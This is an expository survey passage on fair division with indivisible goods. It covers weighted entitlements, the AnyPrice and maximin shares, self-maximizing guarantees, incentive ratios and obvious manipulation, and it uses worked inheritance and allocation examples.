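Weighted EF1 (WEF1) requires the inequality to hold only after removing one good from the envied bundle. Allocation B gives Ana the piano and the painting. It was EF1 when the heirs had equal entitlements, but it is not WEF1 now. Without the painting, Ana's bundle is worth 30 to Ben, so WEF1 requires his own bundle to be worth at least 60 to him, but it is worth only 40.

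The weighted MMS extends the maximin share to unequal entitlements. An agent divides the goods into one bundle for each person and multiplies the value she places on each bundle by the ratio of her entitlement to that person's. Her weighted MMS is the largest she can make the smallest of these scaled values. Ana's best division gives her the painting and the clock, which she values at 32, and gives Ben the piano and the rug, which she values at 68. Ben's entitlement is twice hers, so his bundle counts as 34, and her weighted MMS is 32.

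Ana's weighted MMS depends on how the other entitlements are divided. If two people with a third each took Ben's place, it would fall to 20. *Fair-Share Allocations for Agents with Arbitrary Entitlements* gives a more extreme example, in which one agent is entitled to 99% of 100 identical goods and 100 other agents share the remaining 1%. The first agent's weighted MMS is zero, because there are not enough goods for everyone to get one.

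The same study proposes the AnyPrice share (APS), which depends only on an agent's own valuation and entitlement. Her entitlement is her budget, and an adversary sets prices for the goods that add up to 1. The APS is the value of the best bundle she can be sure to afford, whatever the prices:

APS = min over prices *p* of max { *v*(*S*) : *p*(*S*) ≤ *b* }.

If the piano costs 0.34, the painting 0.33, the clock 0.20 and the rug 0.13, Ana can afford at most 20 points with her budget of 1/3. She can afford at least 20 at any prices, because the piano, the painting, and the clock with the rug are three bundles worth at least 20 each, and one of them must cost 1/3 or less. Her APS is therefore 20. Ben can always afford two of the three goods he values at 30, so his APS is 60.

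| | Ana (1/3) | Ben (2/3) |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional share | 33.3 | 66.7 |
| Weighted MMS | 32 | 60 |
| AnyPrice share | 20 | 60 |
| Value under Allocation A | 60 | 70 |
| Value under Allocation B | 80 | 40 |

### What honest reports would allow

An allocator who knows the valuations can always find a WEF1 allocation. Chakraborty and colleagues do so by letting agents pick one good at a time, with each turn going to the agent who has had the fewest picks relative to her entitlement. Ana would pick once, then Ben twice, and so on. With equal entitlements this is round-robin, so agents can gain from the same lies. They also proved that some allocation is both WEF1 and Pareto-optimal.

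Two agents can always both get their full APS. For any number of agents, *Fair-Share Allocations for Agents with Arbitrary Entitlements* shows that each can be guaranteed at least 3/5 of its APS, or 1/(2 − *b*) of it if that is more, where *b* is the agent's entitlement. An agent with an entitlement of 2/3 is therefore guaranteed 75%. The weighted MMS is much harder to approximate. With *n* agents, the best possible guarantee is 1/*n* of it, according to *Fair Share Allocations for Almost All Agents* (Ezra and Garbuz, 2026).

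Ezra and Garbuz also proved that every agent can get her full APS if the entitlements add up to slightly less than 1 and each is small enough. The theorem applies to very large populations. If the entitlements add up to 0.9, each must be below about 1/900,000.

The 3/5 guarantee comes from a bidding game in which entitlements serve as budgets. In each round, the highest bidder takes any goods she can afford and pays her bid for each. An agent has a strategy that secures 3/5 of her APS however the others bid, so she gets at least that much in every equilibrium. But the game isn't truthful, because her best bids may depend on what the others do.

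### Truthfulness without a lottery

Divisible goods are the simplest case. Giving each agent a fraction *b*ᵢ of every good is truthful for the same reason that equal division is. It is also weighted envy-free and gives everyone exactly her proportional share.

The definition of truthfulness doesn't depend on entitlements, so a truthful mechanism that divides all the indivisible goods between two agents must still be a picking-exchange mechanism. Suppose Ana's entitlement is one third and Ben's is two thirds. If Ana controls two goods that are worth far more to Ben than everything else, he may get neither, although his APS is the value of one of them. Similarly, if Ben controls three goods, Ana may get less than her APS. With many goods, one agent may therefore get only a tiny fraction of their APS, much as under equal entitlements.

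Binary valuations again avoid the problem. Suksompong and Teh (2022), in *On Maximum Weighted Nash Welfare for Binary Valuations*, studied the rule that maximizes

Π *v*ᵢ(*A*ᵢ)^*b*ᵢ

after first giving as many agents as possible something they want. The rule treats ties and unwanted goods as the unweighted version does. They proved that no group can misreport in a way that benefits all its members.

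Suppose Carla wants a, b, c and d, and David wants c, d and e. Carla has an entitlement of 1/3 and David 2/3, so the rule picks the allocation with the largest product *x* · *y*², where *x* and *y* are the numbers of goods Carla and David get. Giving David both contested goods, c and d, yields 2 × 3² = 18, while splitting them yields 3 × 2² = 12, so David gets both. If Carla hides that she wants a, the products become 1 × 3² = 9 and 2 × 2² = 8, and David still gets both. If she also hides that she wants b, she gets one contested good but loses a and b.

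The general proof compares the outcomes when Carla is honest and when she lies. Suppose the lie got her more goods she wants. Some honest agent, say David, would then have fewer, and the rule could pass goods from David to Carla, perhaps through other honest agents, so that everyone along the way receives a good they want. The rule does not make this transfer when Carla is honest, so David's loss must affect the product at least as much as her gain. After the lie, she has more goods and he has fewer, so one more good adds less to the product if it goes to her and more if it goes to him. The rule would therefore move a good back to David, so the lie could not have gotten Carla more goods she wants.

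Entitlements affect how much David's loss counts relative to Carla's gain, but they are public and fixed, so Carla's lie doesn't change them. If her report could also change her entitlement, the argument would fail.

The proof works because each additional good counts for less than the one before, which is also true under many other rules. *Weighted Fair Division with Matroid-Rank Valuations* covers all rules that maximize a weighted sum Σ *b*ᵢ · *f*(*v*ᵢ(*A*ᵢ)), where *f* increases by less with each extra good. Weighted Nash welfare uses the logarithm as *f*.

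The choice of *f* affects fairness. Suppose two agents with entitlements of 1/5 and 4/5 both want every one of seven goods. Weighted Nash welfare gives the first agent one good and the second six, because 1 × 6⁴ = 1,296 is larger than 2 × 5⁴ = 1,250. This isn't WEF1, because even after removing one of the second agent's goods, five goods for an entitlement of 4/5 is a better rate than one good for 1/5. Another rule in the family first gives everyone one good and then counts an agent's second good as 1, her third as 1/2, her fourth as 1/3, and so on. It gives the first agent two goods and the second five, which is WEF1.

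### Lotteries for general valuations

An allocator can also give each agent a *b*ᵢ chance of every good. This is truthful in expectation, and everyone gets her proportional share on average. Ezra and Garbuz use a known rounding method to turn these chances into a lottery in which no agent falls short of her average by more than the value of one good. Ben, who is entitled to two thirds of the inheritance, always gets at least 66.7 − 30 = 36.7 points. But this bound guarantees Ana nothing, since the piano is worth more to her than her proportional share.

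There appears to be no known mechanism that is truthful in expectation and guarantees every agent a constant fraction of her APS ex post for all entitlements. Proportional chances don't provide this guarantee, because even when entitlements are equal they ensure at most 1/*n* of the MMS, which is never larger than the APS.

A truthful lottery for three equal agents may not stay truthful if Ben is treated as two of them, with a third each, because he would control two of the three reports. Its guarantee might also be worthless to him. If the inheritance consisted of two equally valuable paintings, Ben's APS would be one painting, but each of the two agents representing him would have an MMS and a TPS of zero.

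Babaioff and Feige proved that even with honest reports, no lottery can guarantee constant fractions of both the proportional share on average and every achievable share ex post. Suppose there is only one painting and Ben is entitled to more than half. An achievable share can guarantee the painting to anyone entitled to more than half, because at most one person can be. But Ana needs some chance of getting the painting to receive any fraction of her proportional share on average, and whenever she gets it, Ben gets nothing. This doesn't rule out a guarantee based on the APS. Both heirs have an APS of zero here, because the painting could be priced above either one's budget.

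Large random instances are easier. Garg, Narayan and Shen (2025), in *Designing Truthful Mechanisms for Asymptotic Fair Division*, convert each agent's report into bids that add up to 1. Her chance of getting a good rises with the logarithm of her bid for it, and any chances left over go to all the agents in proportion to their entitlements. If she values two goods at 0.8 and 0.2 and bids *b* on the first, the part of her expected value that she can influence is proportional to

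0.8 log *b* + 0.2 log(1 − *b*),

which is largest at *b* = 0.8. Her entitlement multiplies the whole expression, so it doesn't change her best bid.

The mechanism is truthful in expectation, and the allocation is weighted envy-free with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of goods grows. The number of goods required is of order log *n* divided by the smallest entitlement. The result also assumes that values are independent across goods and that any two agents' tastes differ enough on average. It does not guarantee weighted envy-freeness for a particular small inheritance.

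### Entitlements as quotas

When many items arrive over time, an entitlement can serve as a quota, a fixed fraction of the items that an agent must receive. Winning one item then uses up part of her claim on later ones. Yin, Agrawal and Zeevi (2022), in *Online Allocation and Learning in the Presence of Strategic Agents*, studied a rule that adds a fixed bonus to each agent's reports and gives each item to the agent with the highest total. The bonuses ensure that everyone meets her quota. If two agents' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and their quotas are 1/3 and 2/3, the second agent's bonus must be about 0.18 higher.

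Suppose instead that Carla and David are each entitled to half of 240 items. If both are honest, each item goes to whoever values it more, and each expects a total value of 80. If Carla claims that every item is worth 1 to her, she wins the first 120 and reaches her quota. Those items are worth only 0.5 each to her on average, so her expected total falls to 60. The quota therefore leaves her worse off if she exaggerates the value of every item.

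But Carla can gain by exaggerating selectively. If she reports 1 for every item worth more than 0.5 to her and 0 for all others, she gets almost exactly the half of the items she values most. Her total rises to 90. David gets the rest, which are worth no more than average to him, and his total falls to 60.

To discourage this, Yin and colleagues compare the distribution of each agent's reports with that of the others' reports, and stop the whole allocation if they differ too much. Carla would stand out because she reports only zeros and ones. If her reports have to match the others' distribution, she can choose only which items get high reports, and she does best to choose the items she values most. The mechanism is approximately Bayesian incentive compatible, meaning that an agent is very unlikely to gain much by lying if the others are honest. But it assumes that everyone's values come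 from the same distribution, so an honest agent with unusual tastes could cause the allocation to stop, and everyone would lose the remaining items.

Quotas can leave agents worse off for reporting honestly. *Online fair division with arbitrary entitlements* (Chatterjee, Sen and Wang, 2023) considers a food bank that must hand out each donation before the next one arrives. Charities report only whether they want it. A lottery among the interested charities, with chances proportional to their entitlements, is truthful, but an unlucky charity may get nothing all day. A balanced version gives each donation to the interested charity that has received the least relative to its entitlement.

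The balanced version isn't truthful for three charities, even with equal entitlements. Suppose the first charity wants all three donations, the second wants the first and third, and the third wants only the second. If the first charity is honest, it expects 9/8 donations. If it passes up the first donation, the second charity gets it, and the first then has priority over the second for the last donation, which raises its expected total to 5/4. With only two charities, Chatterjee and colleagues found that a charity never gains by passing up a donation it wants when each donation is worth either 0 or 1, whatever the entitlements.

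### Claims under false names

All these rules assume that the allocator knows who the agents are. Suppose three people have equal claims, but one registers under two names. The allocator sees four agents, each with a claim of 1/4, so the double registrant's total claim grows from 1/3 to 1/2, and each honest person's claim shrinks from 1/3 to 1/4. If Ana is one of the honest claimants, her APS drops from 20 to 8.

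If a mechanism treats every name as an equal claimant and guarantees each its proportional share, even if only on average, an agent can sometimes gain by registering under a false name. When *n* people have the same valuation, at least one of them gets no more than 1/*n* of the total value. If she registered twice, her two names would together be guaranteed at least 2/(*n* + 1), which is more.

If no one verifies entitlements, properties that otherwise seem desirable can reward false claims. Under the rules in *Weighted Fair Division with Matroid-Rank Valuations*, a larger entitlement never makes an agent worse off, so she risks nothing by overstating hers unless someone checks. Adding an agent also never makes the existing agents better off under these rules, so a false identity can only hurt the honest agents or leave them as they were.

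An allocator can limit the damage by fixing the total entitlement of each group. For example, if a will gives each branch of a family a third, an heir who invents a sibling only divides her own branch's share. Proportional division is then safe, because her names together get the same fraction as before. The food bank's simple lottery is safe for the same reason.

Even then, an agent can gain under weighted Nash welfare by splitting her entitlement. In the example with seven goods, the agent with an entitlement of 1/5 got one good. If she splits her entitlement among six names, she gets six goods and the other agent gets one, because the rule first maximizes the number of names that get something. The alternative rule that achieved WEF1 is just as vulnerable. A third rule in the family counts an agent's first good as 1, her second as 1/2, her third as 1/3, and so on. Under that rule, she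 gets one good if she doesn't split her entitlement and nothing if she does.

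## Which fairness guarantees give an agent no reason to misreport?

A truthful mechanism makes honesty an agent's best way to get a good bundle, while a weaker aim is to make it her best way to get a good guarantee. Guaranteeing each agent her maximin share (MMS) achieves this weaker aim, but guaranteeing a fixed fraction of it does not. For additive valuations, an allocator can give each agent a guarantee that is worth at least two thirds of her MMS and that she cannot improve by lying. This requires no lottery and works for any number of agents. No known truthful mechanism guarantees as much for three or more agents. However, the incentive works only for agents who judge a guarantee by the worst outcome it allows.

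### A share as a contract

In the contract Babaioff and Feige describe, a bundle is acceptable if, according to the agent's report, it is worth at least her share. The allocator may give her any acceptable bundle, so her guarantee is the true value of the worst acceptable bundle.

Suppose the allocator promises Ana and Ben their MMS. Ana values the piano at 60, the painting at 20, the clock at 12 and the rug at 8, so her MMS is 40. If she reports these values honestly, a bundle keeps the promise only if it contains the piano or all three other goods, so she is guaranteed at least 40. Under the maximum Nash welfare rule, she gained by reporting 50 for the piano, 50 for the painting and nothing for the rest. Here, the same report would raise her calculated MMS to 50, but the painting alone would then keep the promise, so her guarantee would fall to 20.

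A share is feasible if some allocation gives every agent an acceptable bundle, whatever valuations they report. It is self-maximizing if no misreport can raise an agent's guarantee. In symbols, let *s*(*v*′) be the share for a report *v*′. An agent whose true valuation is *v* then has the guarantee

*G*(*v*, *v*′) = min { *v*(*S*) : *v*′(*S*) ≥ *s*(*v*′) },

where *S* ranges over all bundles. The share is self-maximizing if *G*(*v*, *v*) ≥ *G*(*v*, *v*′) for every *v* and *v*′. Babaioff and Feige also want a share to be easy to compute, so that an agent can check whether the allocator has kept his promise.

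### The *n*-th best good

The value of an agent's *n*-th best good is a simple share that meets all three requirements. With two agents, it is 20 for Ana and 30 for Ben. It is feasible because the agents can take one good each in turn, with the last agent also getting everything left. When an agent's turn comes, at most *n* − 1 goods are gone, so at least one of her *n* best is still there.

The share is self-maximizing because each of the *n* goods an agent ranks highest in her report is acceptable on its own. Among any *n* goods, at least one is worth no more to her than her true *n*-th best, and the allocator may give her only that one. For example, if Ana reports the clock and the rug as her favourites, the allocator may give her only the rug.

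The allocator can make a better promise with the same procedure. Everyone but the last agent gets one of her *n* − 1 best goods, and the last agent gets *m* − *n* + 1 of the *m* goods, so the allocator can promise each agent the value of her (*n* − 1)-th best good or of her *m* − *n* + 1 worst goods together, whichever is smaller. This share is also self-maximizing. It raises Ana's promise from 20 to 40 and leaves Ben's at 30. But when there are many goods of similar value, both shares are a tiny fraction of the MMS.

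### Why a fraction of the MMS rewards lying

The maximin share (MMS) is self-maximizing. Whatever an agent reports, her best division according to that report consists of *n* acceptable bundles. By her true valuation, the worst of these is worth at most her true MMS, because no division has a worst bundle worth more than that. The allocator may give her that bundle, so misreporting cannot guarantee her more than her true MMS.

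With three or more agents, the MMS is not always feasible, so an allocator might promise three quarters of it instead. Babaioff and Feige show that this gives agents a reason to lie. Their example, with two agents and the values scaled to 100, is this:

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 100 | 75 | 25 |
| Misreport | 100 | 50 | 50 |

The agent's MMS is 100 under both reports, because she can put x in one bundle and y and z in the other. The allocator therefore promises her 75 either way. If she is honest, y is acceptable on its own, and her guarantee is 75. If she misreports, neither y nor z is enough alone, so every acceptable bundle contains x or both y and z, and her guarantee rises to 100. The example extends to more agents if we add a good worth 100 for each additional agent, and similar examples exist for every fraction between 0 and 1.

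The lie works because of the gap between the promised 75 and the 100 that her division supports. Moving value from y to z keeps that bundle's total the same, so the promise doesn't change, but y falls below the threshold. If the allocator promised the full MMS, this gap would not exist.

The proportional share is self-maximizing for two agents but not for three. Suppose one of three agents values four goods at 5, 4, 4 and 2. Her proportional share is 5, so she may get only the first good. If she reports 4, 4, 4 and 3, her share is still 5, but no single good is acceptable. She must then get at least two goods, and the worst pair is truly worth 6 to her. The same lie works for the truncated proportional share (TPS), because no good is worth more than 5 in either report and so the cap has no effect.

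### Letting the allocator choose the best report

Babaioff and Feige proved that an allocator can replace any feasible share that rewards lying with another that is feasible, self-maximizing and never smaller.

The proof starts with a method that always delivers the original share. Each report an agent could make guarantees her at least the true value of the worst bundle the method might give her, depending on what the others report. Her new share is the largest of these guarantees. To deliver it, the allocator collects the agents' valuations, replaces each with the report that has the largest guarantee for that agent, and runs the original method. An agent can't improve her guarantee by misreporting because the allocator already chooses the best report for her. The new share is at least as large as the old one because her true valuation is among the reports he considers. The revelation principle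 rests on a similar idea.

In the example with x, y and z, this raises the agent's share from 75 to 100. The allocator could also start from 7/9 of the MMS, the best known fraction. But when there are many goods, the lists are far too long to compute, so agents could not check the promise in practice.

### Why no share is best for every agent

No feasible share can exceed the maximin share (MMS). If one did, the allocator would have to give every agent more than her MMS when all *n* agents had the same valuation, which is impossible by definition. With two agents and additive valuations, the MMS is feasible, so it is the best share an allocator can promise. With three or more, Babaioff and Feige proved that no feasible share is at least as large as every other feasible share, or even as large as every self-maximizing one.

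The proof uses shares based on picking orders. For a fixed order of turns, an agent's share is the value of the worst bundle anyone would get if all agents had her additive valuation and always took the best remaining good. Such a share is feasible because agents with their actual valuations can pick in the same order and each get at least their share. It is also self-maximizing.

Different orders favour different valuations, as Ana and Ben's inheritance illustrates:

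| Order of turns | Ana's share | Ben's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 2, 2 | 40 | 30 |
| 1, 2, 1, 2 | 28 | 40 |

For any additive valuation, some picking order gives one picker a share equal to the maximin share (MMS). This order starts from the agent's MMS division, which makes the least valuable bundle as valuable as possible. Each picker is assigned one bundle and picks at the turns that match the agent's ranking of the goods in it. A share at least as large as every picking-order share must therefore be at least the MMS for every valuation, and no allocator can always give that much to three or more agents.

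### Shares worth two thirds of the MMS

A picking order uses only rankings, so no single order can guarantee a fixed fraction of the MMS as the number of agents grows. Babaioff and Feige therefore allow many divisions, each described by the ranks of the goods in each bundle. An agent's values determine which allowed division is best, and the agent's share is the value of the worst bundle in that division. If every division is allowed, this share is the MMS.

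Every share of this kind is self-maximizing. Suppose an agent misreports, and consider the pattern of ranks that is best for her report. If we apply this pattern to her true ranking, some bundle *B* is worth no more than her honest share. The allocator can find an acceptable bundle that is worth no more to her than *B*. For each rank *r* in *B*, the allocator takes the good she truly values least among the *r* goods she ranked highest in her report, skipping any already taken. According to her report, these goods are worth at least as much as the bundle with the same ranks in the best division for that report, but their true value is no more than her honest share.

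To make the share feasible, Babaioff and Feige allow only nested divisions. In a nested division, the first bundle contains the best good and possibly some of the worst, the second contains the next best good and some of the next worst, and so on towards the middle of the ranking. Only the last three bundles may contain any number of goods from the top. For example, suppose one of four agents values ten goods at 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1. Her MMS is 5, but her best nested division has two bundles with a 3 and a 1 and two bundles with three 2s, so her nested share is 4.

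This share is at least 2*n*/(3*n* − 1) of the MMS, which is 71% for five agents and approaches two thirds as *n* grows. For up to four agents, it is at least 80%. An agent can compute it quickly, and the allocator can quickly find an allocation that delivers it.

By an earlier result, it is enough to find such an allocation when all agents rank the goods in the same order. The allocator starts a bundle with the best good, adds goods from the bottom of the ranking until the bundle satisfies an agent, and gives it to her. He repeats this until three agents remain. Each of them can divide the remaining goods into three nested bundles with four cuts in the ranking. Two agents' cuts together create at most nine stretches of goods, and matching each bundle in one agent's division with each bundle in the other's gives nine pairs. The first and last stretches both belong to the outermost bundle in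 each division, so at most eight pairs can overlap. At least one pair therefore has no good in common, and Babaioff and Feige show that this is enough to satisfy all three agents.

A newer share also covers valuations that are not additive. *The Power of Share-Based Notions in Proving Envy-Based Fairness Guarantees* (Akrami, Feige and colleagues, 2026) defines the residual maximin share as the largest value *t* such that, however others take *k* bundles that are each worth less than *t* to the agent, she can divide the remaining goods into *n* − *k* bundles worth at least *t* each. This lets the allocator satisfy some agents first without harming the rest. The share is feasible and self-maximizing whenever extra goods never make an agent worse off. For additive valuations, it is at least two thirds of the MMS, but computing it is NP-hard. For some other valuations, it can be as low as 1/*n*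 of the MMS.

### Unequal entitlements

The definitions carry over to unequal entitlements, with the agent's entitlement replacing the number of agents. As before, no feasible share is at least as large as every other, but the upper limit changes. Suppose an agent is entitled to 30% of the goods. Two others might have the same entitlement and valuation, so no feasible share can exceed her MMS for three agents. In general, Babaioff and Feige round an entitlement up to the nearest fraction of the form 1/*k* and use the MMS for *k* agents as the limit.

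If Ana is entitled to a third of the inheritance and Ben to two thirds, her limit is 20 and his is 100, the value of the whole inheritance. As in the earlier example with one painting, a feasible share can guarantee everything to anyone entitled to more than half. Such a share is hardly fair to Ana, but it shows that Ben's limit can't be lower than 100.

An allocator can always give every agent at least half her limit, and therefore at least half of any feasible share she might prefer. No larger fraction can be guaranteed in general. Suppose three agents with entitlements of 35%, 35% and 30% divide four identical goods. Their limits are two, two and one, which add up to five, so either the third agent gets nothing or one of the others gets at most one good, which is half her limit.

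The AnyPrice share is self-maximizing, but half the limit is not, since it equals half the MMS when entitlements are equal. At the prices that are worst for an agent's true valuation, every bundle she can afford is worth at most her AnyPrice share. Whatever she reports, at least one of those bundles is acceptable under her report, so lying cannot raise the value she is guaranteed. Two agents can always both get their AnyPrice shares, so the allocator can promise Ana 20 and Ben 60, and neither can raise that guarantee by misreporting.

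### Safe but not always optimal

A self-maximizing share does not make the allocator's mechanism truthful, because it only ensures that lying can't improve an agent's guarantee. Round-robin always gives each agent at least the value of her *n*-th best good, yet Carla could raise the value of her bundle from 6 to 9 by claiming to prefer y to x. This lie need not weaken her guarantee, since her second-best good is worth 4 to her, and if she swaps the values of x and y in her report, the worst acceptable bundle is still worth 4.

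Honesty is still a safe strategy because it guarantees an agent a certain value whatever the others do. Any feasible share provides this guarantee, even one that is not self-maximizing.

A guarantee to honest agents also limits the damage when everyone lies. In an equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing only her own report, so if the allocator uses no lottery, each agent gets at least what an honest report would guarantee her. Some methods have no such equilibrium. But Babaioff and Feige proved that one exists for any feasible share if the agents report in turn, each seeing the earlier reports, and the allocator then chooses among the acceptable allocations by a fixed rule.

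### Envy and safe strategies

The equilibrium argument fails for envy-based notions. If an agent lies and gets a bundle she values at least as much as the one she would get by being honest, that bundle still meets her share guarantee. But the allocation may not be EF1 for her, because her lie can also change what the others get. Her envy can rise even when her value does, as happened to the first cutter in the Selfridge-Conway example.

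An honest agent gets an allocation that is EF1 by her own valuation, but her bundle may still be worth little to her. Suppose one of five agents values four large goods at 5 each and five small ones at 1 each. If she gets one small good and each of the others gets a large and a small one, the allocation is EF1 for her, but her bundle is worth only 1, a fifth of her MMS.

Turning an envy-based notion into a share can introduce a new reason to lie. An agent's minimum EFX share is the value of the worst bundle she could hold while the other goods are divided so that the allocation satisfies EFX for her. In a two-agent example from Akrami and colleagues, an agent who values five goods at 5, 3, 3, 3 and 1 has a share of 6. If she reports only 4 for the first good, her share rises to 7, and every bundle that meets the new share is worth at least 7 at her true values. A self-maximizing share never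 rises when an agent lowers her reported values, because she could otherwise improve her guarantee by understating them.

Allocators can still limit envy when the guarantee they promise isn't based on it. Akrami and colleagues proved that there is always an allocation that gives every agent her residual maximin share and is also envy-free up to one item (EF1).

### How pessimistic must an agent be?

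A self-maximizing share gives an agent a reason to be honest if she knows nothing about the others' reports or the allocator's method and cares only about the worst case. This worst case can happen if nobody else wants anything in her worst acceptable bundle, because the allocator can then give her exactly that bundle and everything else to the others. Babaioff and Feige note that, for additive valuations, this can happen even if the allocator maximizes the total reported value after meeting everyone's share.

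The same pessimism makes an equal cut optimal in cut-and-choose, but participants in the experiment by Kyropoulou and colleagues moved away from equal cuts as they learned about the other agent. An agent who has a good idea of the others' reports and knows how the allocator chooses among acceptable allocations can try out different reports in advance and submit the one that benefits them most. Publishing the method makes the allocation easier to check but also easier to manipulate in this way.

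A larger guaranteed share leaves an agent less to gain and more to lose by lying, but it also leaves the allocator fewer allocations to choose from, which can prevent him from maximizing total value or Nash welfare. It never prevents Pareto optimality, because an improvement that makes nobody worse off still gives every agent at least her share. Babaioff and Feige suggest that the allocator promise a share he can always deliver, such as the nested share, and separately announce that he will try to give everyone the full maximin share. If he fails to give everyone the maximin share, agents can still hold him to the promised one.

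## How much can misreporting gain, and how fair is the outcome when everyone does it?

Truthful mechanisms often guarantee so little fairness that an allocator may prefer a fairer rule that sometimes lets agents gain by lying. Researchers compare these rules by how much an agent can gain from a lie and how much she has to know to gain from it. They have also studied how fair the allocation is when all agents misreport in their own interest.

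### The incentive ratio

The incentive ratio of a mechanism is the largest factor by which any agent can multiply her value by misreporting. In the notation used earlier, it is the largest possible value of

*v*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ(*b*ᵢ, *b*₋ᵢ)) / *v*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ(*v*ᵢ, *b*₋ᵢ)).

A truthful mechanism has a ratio of 1. Under round-robin, Carla multiplied her value by 1.5 by taking the contested good y before x. If she valued x at 5, y at almost 5 and the other goods at nothing, the same lie would nearly double her value.

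Under round-robin, no lie can more than double the value an agent would get by reporting honestly. Tao and Yang (2023), in *Fair and Almost Truthful Mechanisms for Additive Valuations and Beyond*, prove this by comparing an honest run with a dishonest one. They need only consider a liar who picks first, because a later agent can't affect the picks before her own. At each point, they list the goods the liar already has in the dishonest run, plus those that are gone in the honest run but still available in the dishonest one.

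- On the liar's turn, the list grows by at most two goods: the one she would honestly have picked and the one she takes instead. Any good that joins the list was available to her in the honest run too, so it is worth no more to her than her honest pick.
- On another agent's turn, the list doesn't grow. The only good that can join it is the one that agent takes in the honest run, and only if she passes it over in the dishonest run. She must then have taken a good she prefers. That good was already gone in the honest run, so it was on the list, and the good she passes over replaces it. The new good is worth no more to the liar than any of the liar's honest picks so far, because the liar could have taken it instead.

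The final list is the liar's bundle. For each of her honest picks, it contains at most two goods, each worth no more to her than that pick.

The ratio measures only the liar's gain. If David had valued y at 1,000 instead of 5, Carla's lie would have cut his value from 1,002 to 5, and her gain would still have been 50%.

### Can another EF1 mechanism do better?

Tao and Yang proved that no deterministic EF1 mechanism has a ratio below 1.5. Their proof adapts the Control Lemma. Suppose such a mechanism existed, and let Carla and David divide seven goods. Each good then has a controller, who gets it whenever she values it at least 1.5 times as much as all the other goods together. One of the two, say Carla, must control at least four goods, which we call a, b, c and d. The other three are worthless to both. The table lists the values of a, b, c and d in order:

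| | Carla | David | Carla gets | David gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | a, b | c, d |
| 2 | 10, 15, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | a, b | c, d |
| 3 | 10, 15, 0, 0 | 0, 10, 1, 1 | a, b | c, d |
| 4 | 15, 10, 0, 0 | 10, 10, 1, 1 | a, not b | b, not a |
| 5 | 15, 10, 0, 0 | 0, 10, 1, 1 | ? | ? |

In the first case, EF1 requires Carla and David to get two goods each, and we call Carla's a and b. In the second case, David must still get two goods. Carla must get both a and b, because otherwise her value would be at most 15, and she could raise it to 25 by reporting as in the first case.

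In the third case, Carla gets b because she controls it. David must get c and d, because otherwise he could at least double his value by reporting as in the second case. He can't also get a, because he would then give his third-case report in the second case to get three goods instead of two. In the fourth case, Carla gets a because she controls it, and EF1 requires David to get b.

The fifth case is impossible. Carla could get a and b by reporting as she does in the third case, so she must get both. That leaves David with items worth at most 2 to him, but he could get b, which he values at 10, by reporting as he does in the fourth case.

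The best ratio for EF1 mechanisms with additive valuations therefore lies between 1.5 and 2. Tao and Yang show that the envy-graph procedure, a standard way to find EF1 allocations for any valuations, has an infinite ratio even when valuations are additive, so EF1 alone doesn't keep the ratio low.

Other valuations can make lying more profitable. A valuation is subadditive if a bundle is never worth more than the sum of its parts. It is cancelable if an agent who prefers one bundle to another still prefers it after the same good is removed from both. If valuations have both properties, round-robin is still EF1 with a ratio of 2, and no EF1 mechanism can have a ratio below about 1.62.

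Without subadditivity, every mechanism that guarantees even a tiny fraction of EF1 has an infinite incentive ratio. Under some cancelable valuations, a bundle is worth the product of its goods' values, which magnifies small advantages. For example, raising a sum from 15 to 25 increases it by 67%, but raising a product from 2¹⁵ to 2²⁵ multiplies it by 1,024.

Tao and Yang studied a version of round-robin for submodular valuations, in which a good adds less value the more an agent already has. On each turn, an agent picks the good that adds most to her bundle. This guarantees half of EF1, meaning that an agent's bundle is worth at least half as much to her as any other bundle with one good removed. With *n* agents, the incentive ratio is *n*. An agent can gain by misreporting so that others take goods that make them less interested in the ones she wants. For example, someone who has taken a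 season ticket no longer competes for single tickets.

### Lying in groups

Huang and colleagues extended the incentive ratio to coalitions of up to *c* agents. They measured by what factor every member can gain at once, and by what factor one member can gain if no member loses:

| Rule | All members gain | One gains, none loses |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum Nash welfare, divisible goods | 2 | *c* + 1 |
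| Probabilistic serial | *c* + 1 | *c* + 1 |
| Round-robin | *c* + 1 | unlimited if *c* ≥ 2 |

All three rules have a ratio of 2 for a single liar, but maximum Nash welfare best limits what groups can gain by lying. The proof uses the market in which each agent has one token. When a coalition of *c* agents lowers the price of some goods by lying, honest agents spend more on them, so the coalition can't gain from those goods overall. For the remaining goods, it can't get more than its *c* tokens will buy. The members' gains, each as a fraction of the value she gets when the coalition is honest, therefore add up to at most *c*. Each member can at most double her value if they share these gains equally, while a member who gets all of them can multiply hers by up to *c* + 1.

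Round-robin has no such limit. Suppose Carla, David and Eva pick in that order:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 102 | 101 | 100 | 0 |
| David | 100 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Eva | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

If everyone is honest, Carla gets a and d, David gets b, and Eva gets c. If Carla takes c first, David gets a, Eva gets d, and Carla then gets b. Carla's value rises from 102 to 201 and David's from 1 to 100. David gains the difference between his values for a and b, which could be any size. He reports honestly, and Carla would profit from this lie even without an agreement with him.

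### Best and worst cases

The incentive ratio assumes a liar who knows everyone's reports. In 2020, Peter Troyan and Thayer Morrill proposed a test for people who consider only the best and worst possible outcomes. A profitable lie is an obvious manipulation if its best case is better than honesty's best case, or its worst case is better than honesty's worst case. They call a mechanism "not obviously manipulable" if it allows no such lies.

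Cut-and-choose fails this test. An honest cutter always gets half, so any uneven cut has a better best case, though a worse worst case. Josué Ortega and Erel Segal-Halevi showed in *Obvious Manipulations in Cake-Cutting* (2022) that a procedure called leftmost leaves passes the test and is proportional. Each of *n* agents marks the point where the cake to its left is worth 1/*n* of the total to her. The agent with the leftmost mark takes that piece and leaves, and the others divide the rest in the same way. An honest agent gets at least 1/*n*, and no lie can guarantee more. Lying can't improve the best case either, because an honest agent may already get almost everything if the others leave with slivers.

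For indivisible goods, Alexandros Psomas and Paritosh Verma showed in *Fair and Efficient Allocations without Obvious Manipulations* (2022) that round-robin is not obviously manipulable. In the best case for an honest agent, nobody else wants her favourite items, and she gets as many of them as she has turns. In the worst case, everyone shares her ranking, and she would do no better by lying, because the others would take the good items she passed up. They also proved that any method for finding EF1 allocations can be turned into an EF1 mechanism that is not obviously manipulable. Maximum Nash welfare, however, is obviously manipulable.

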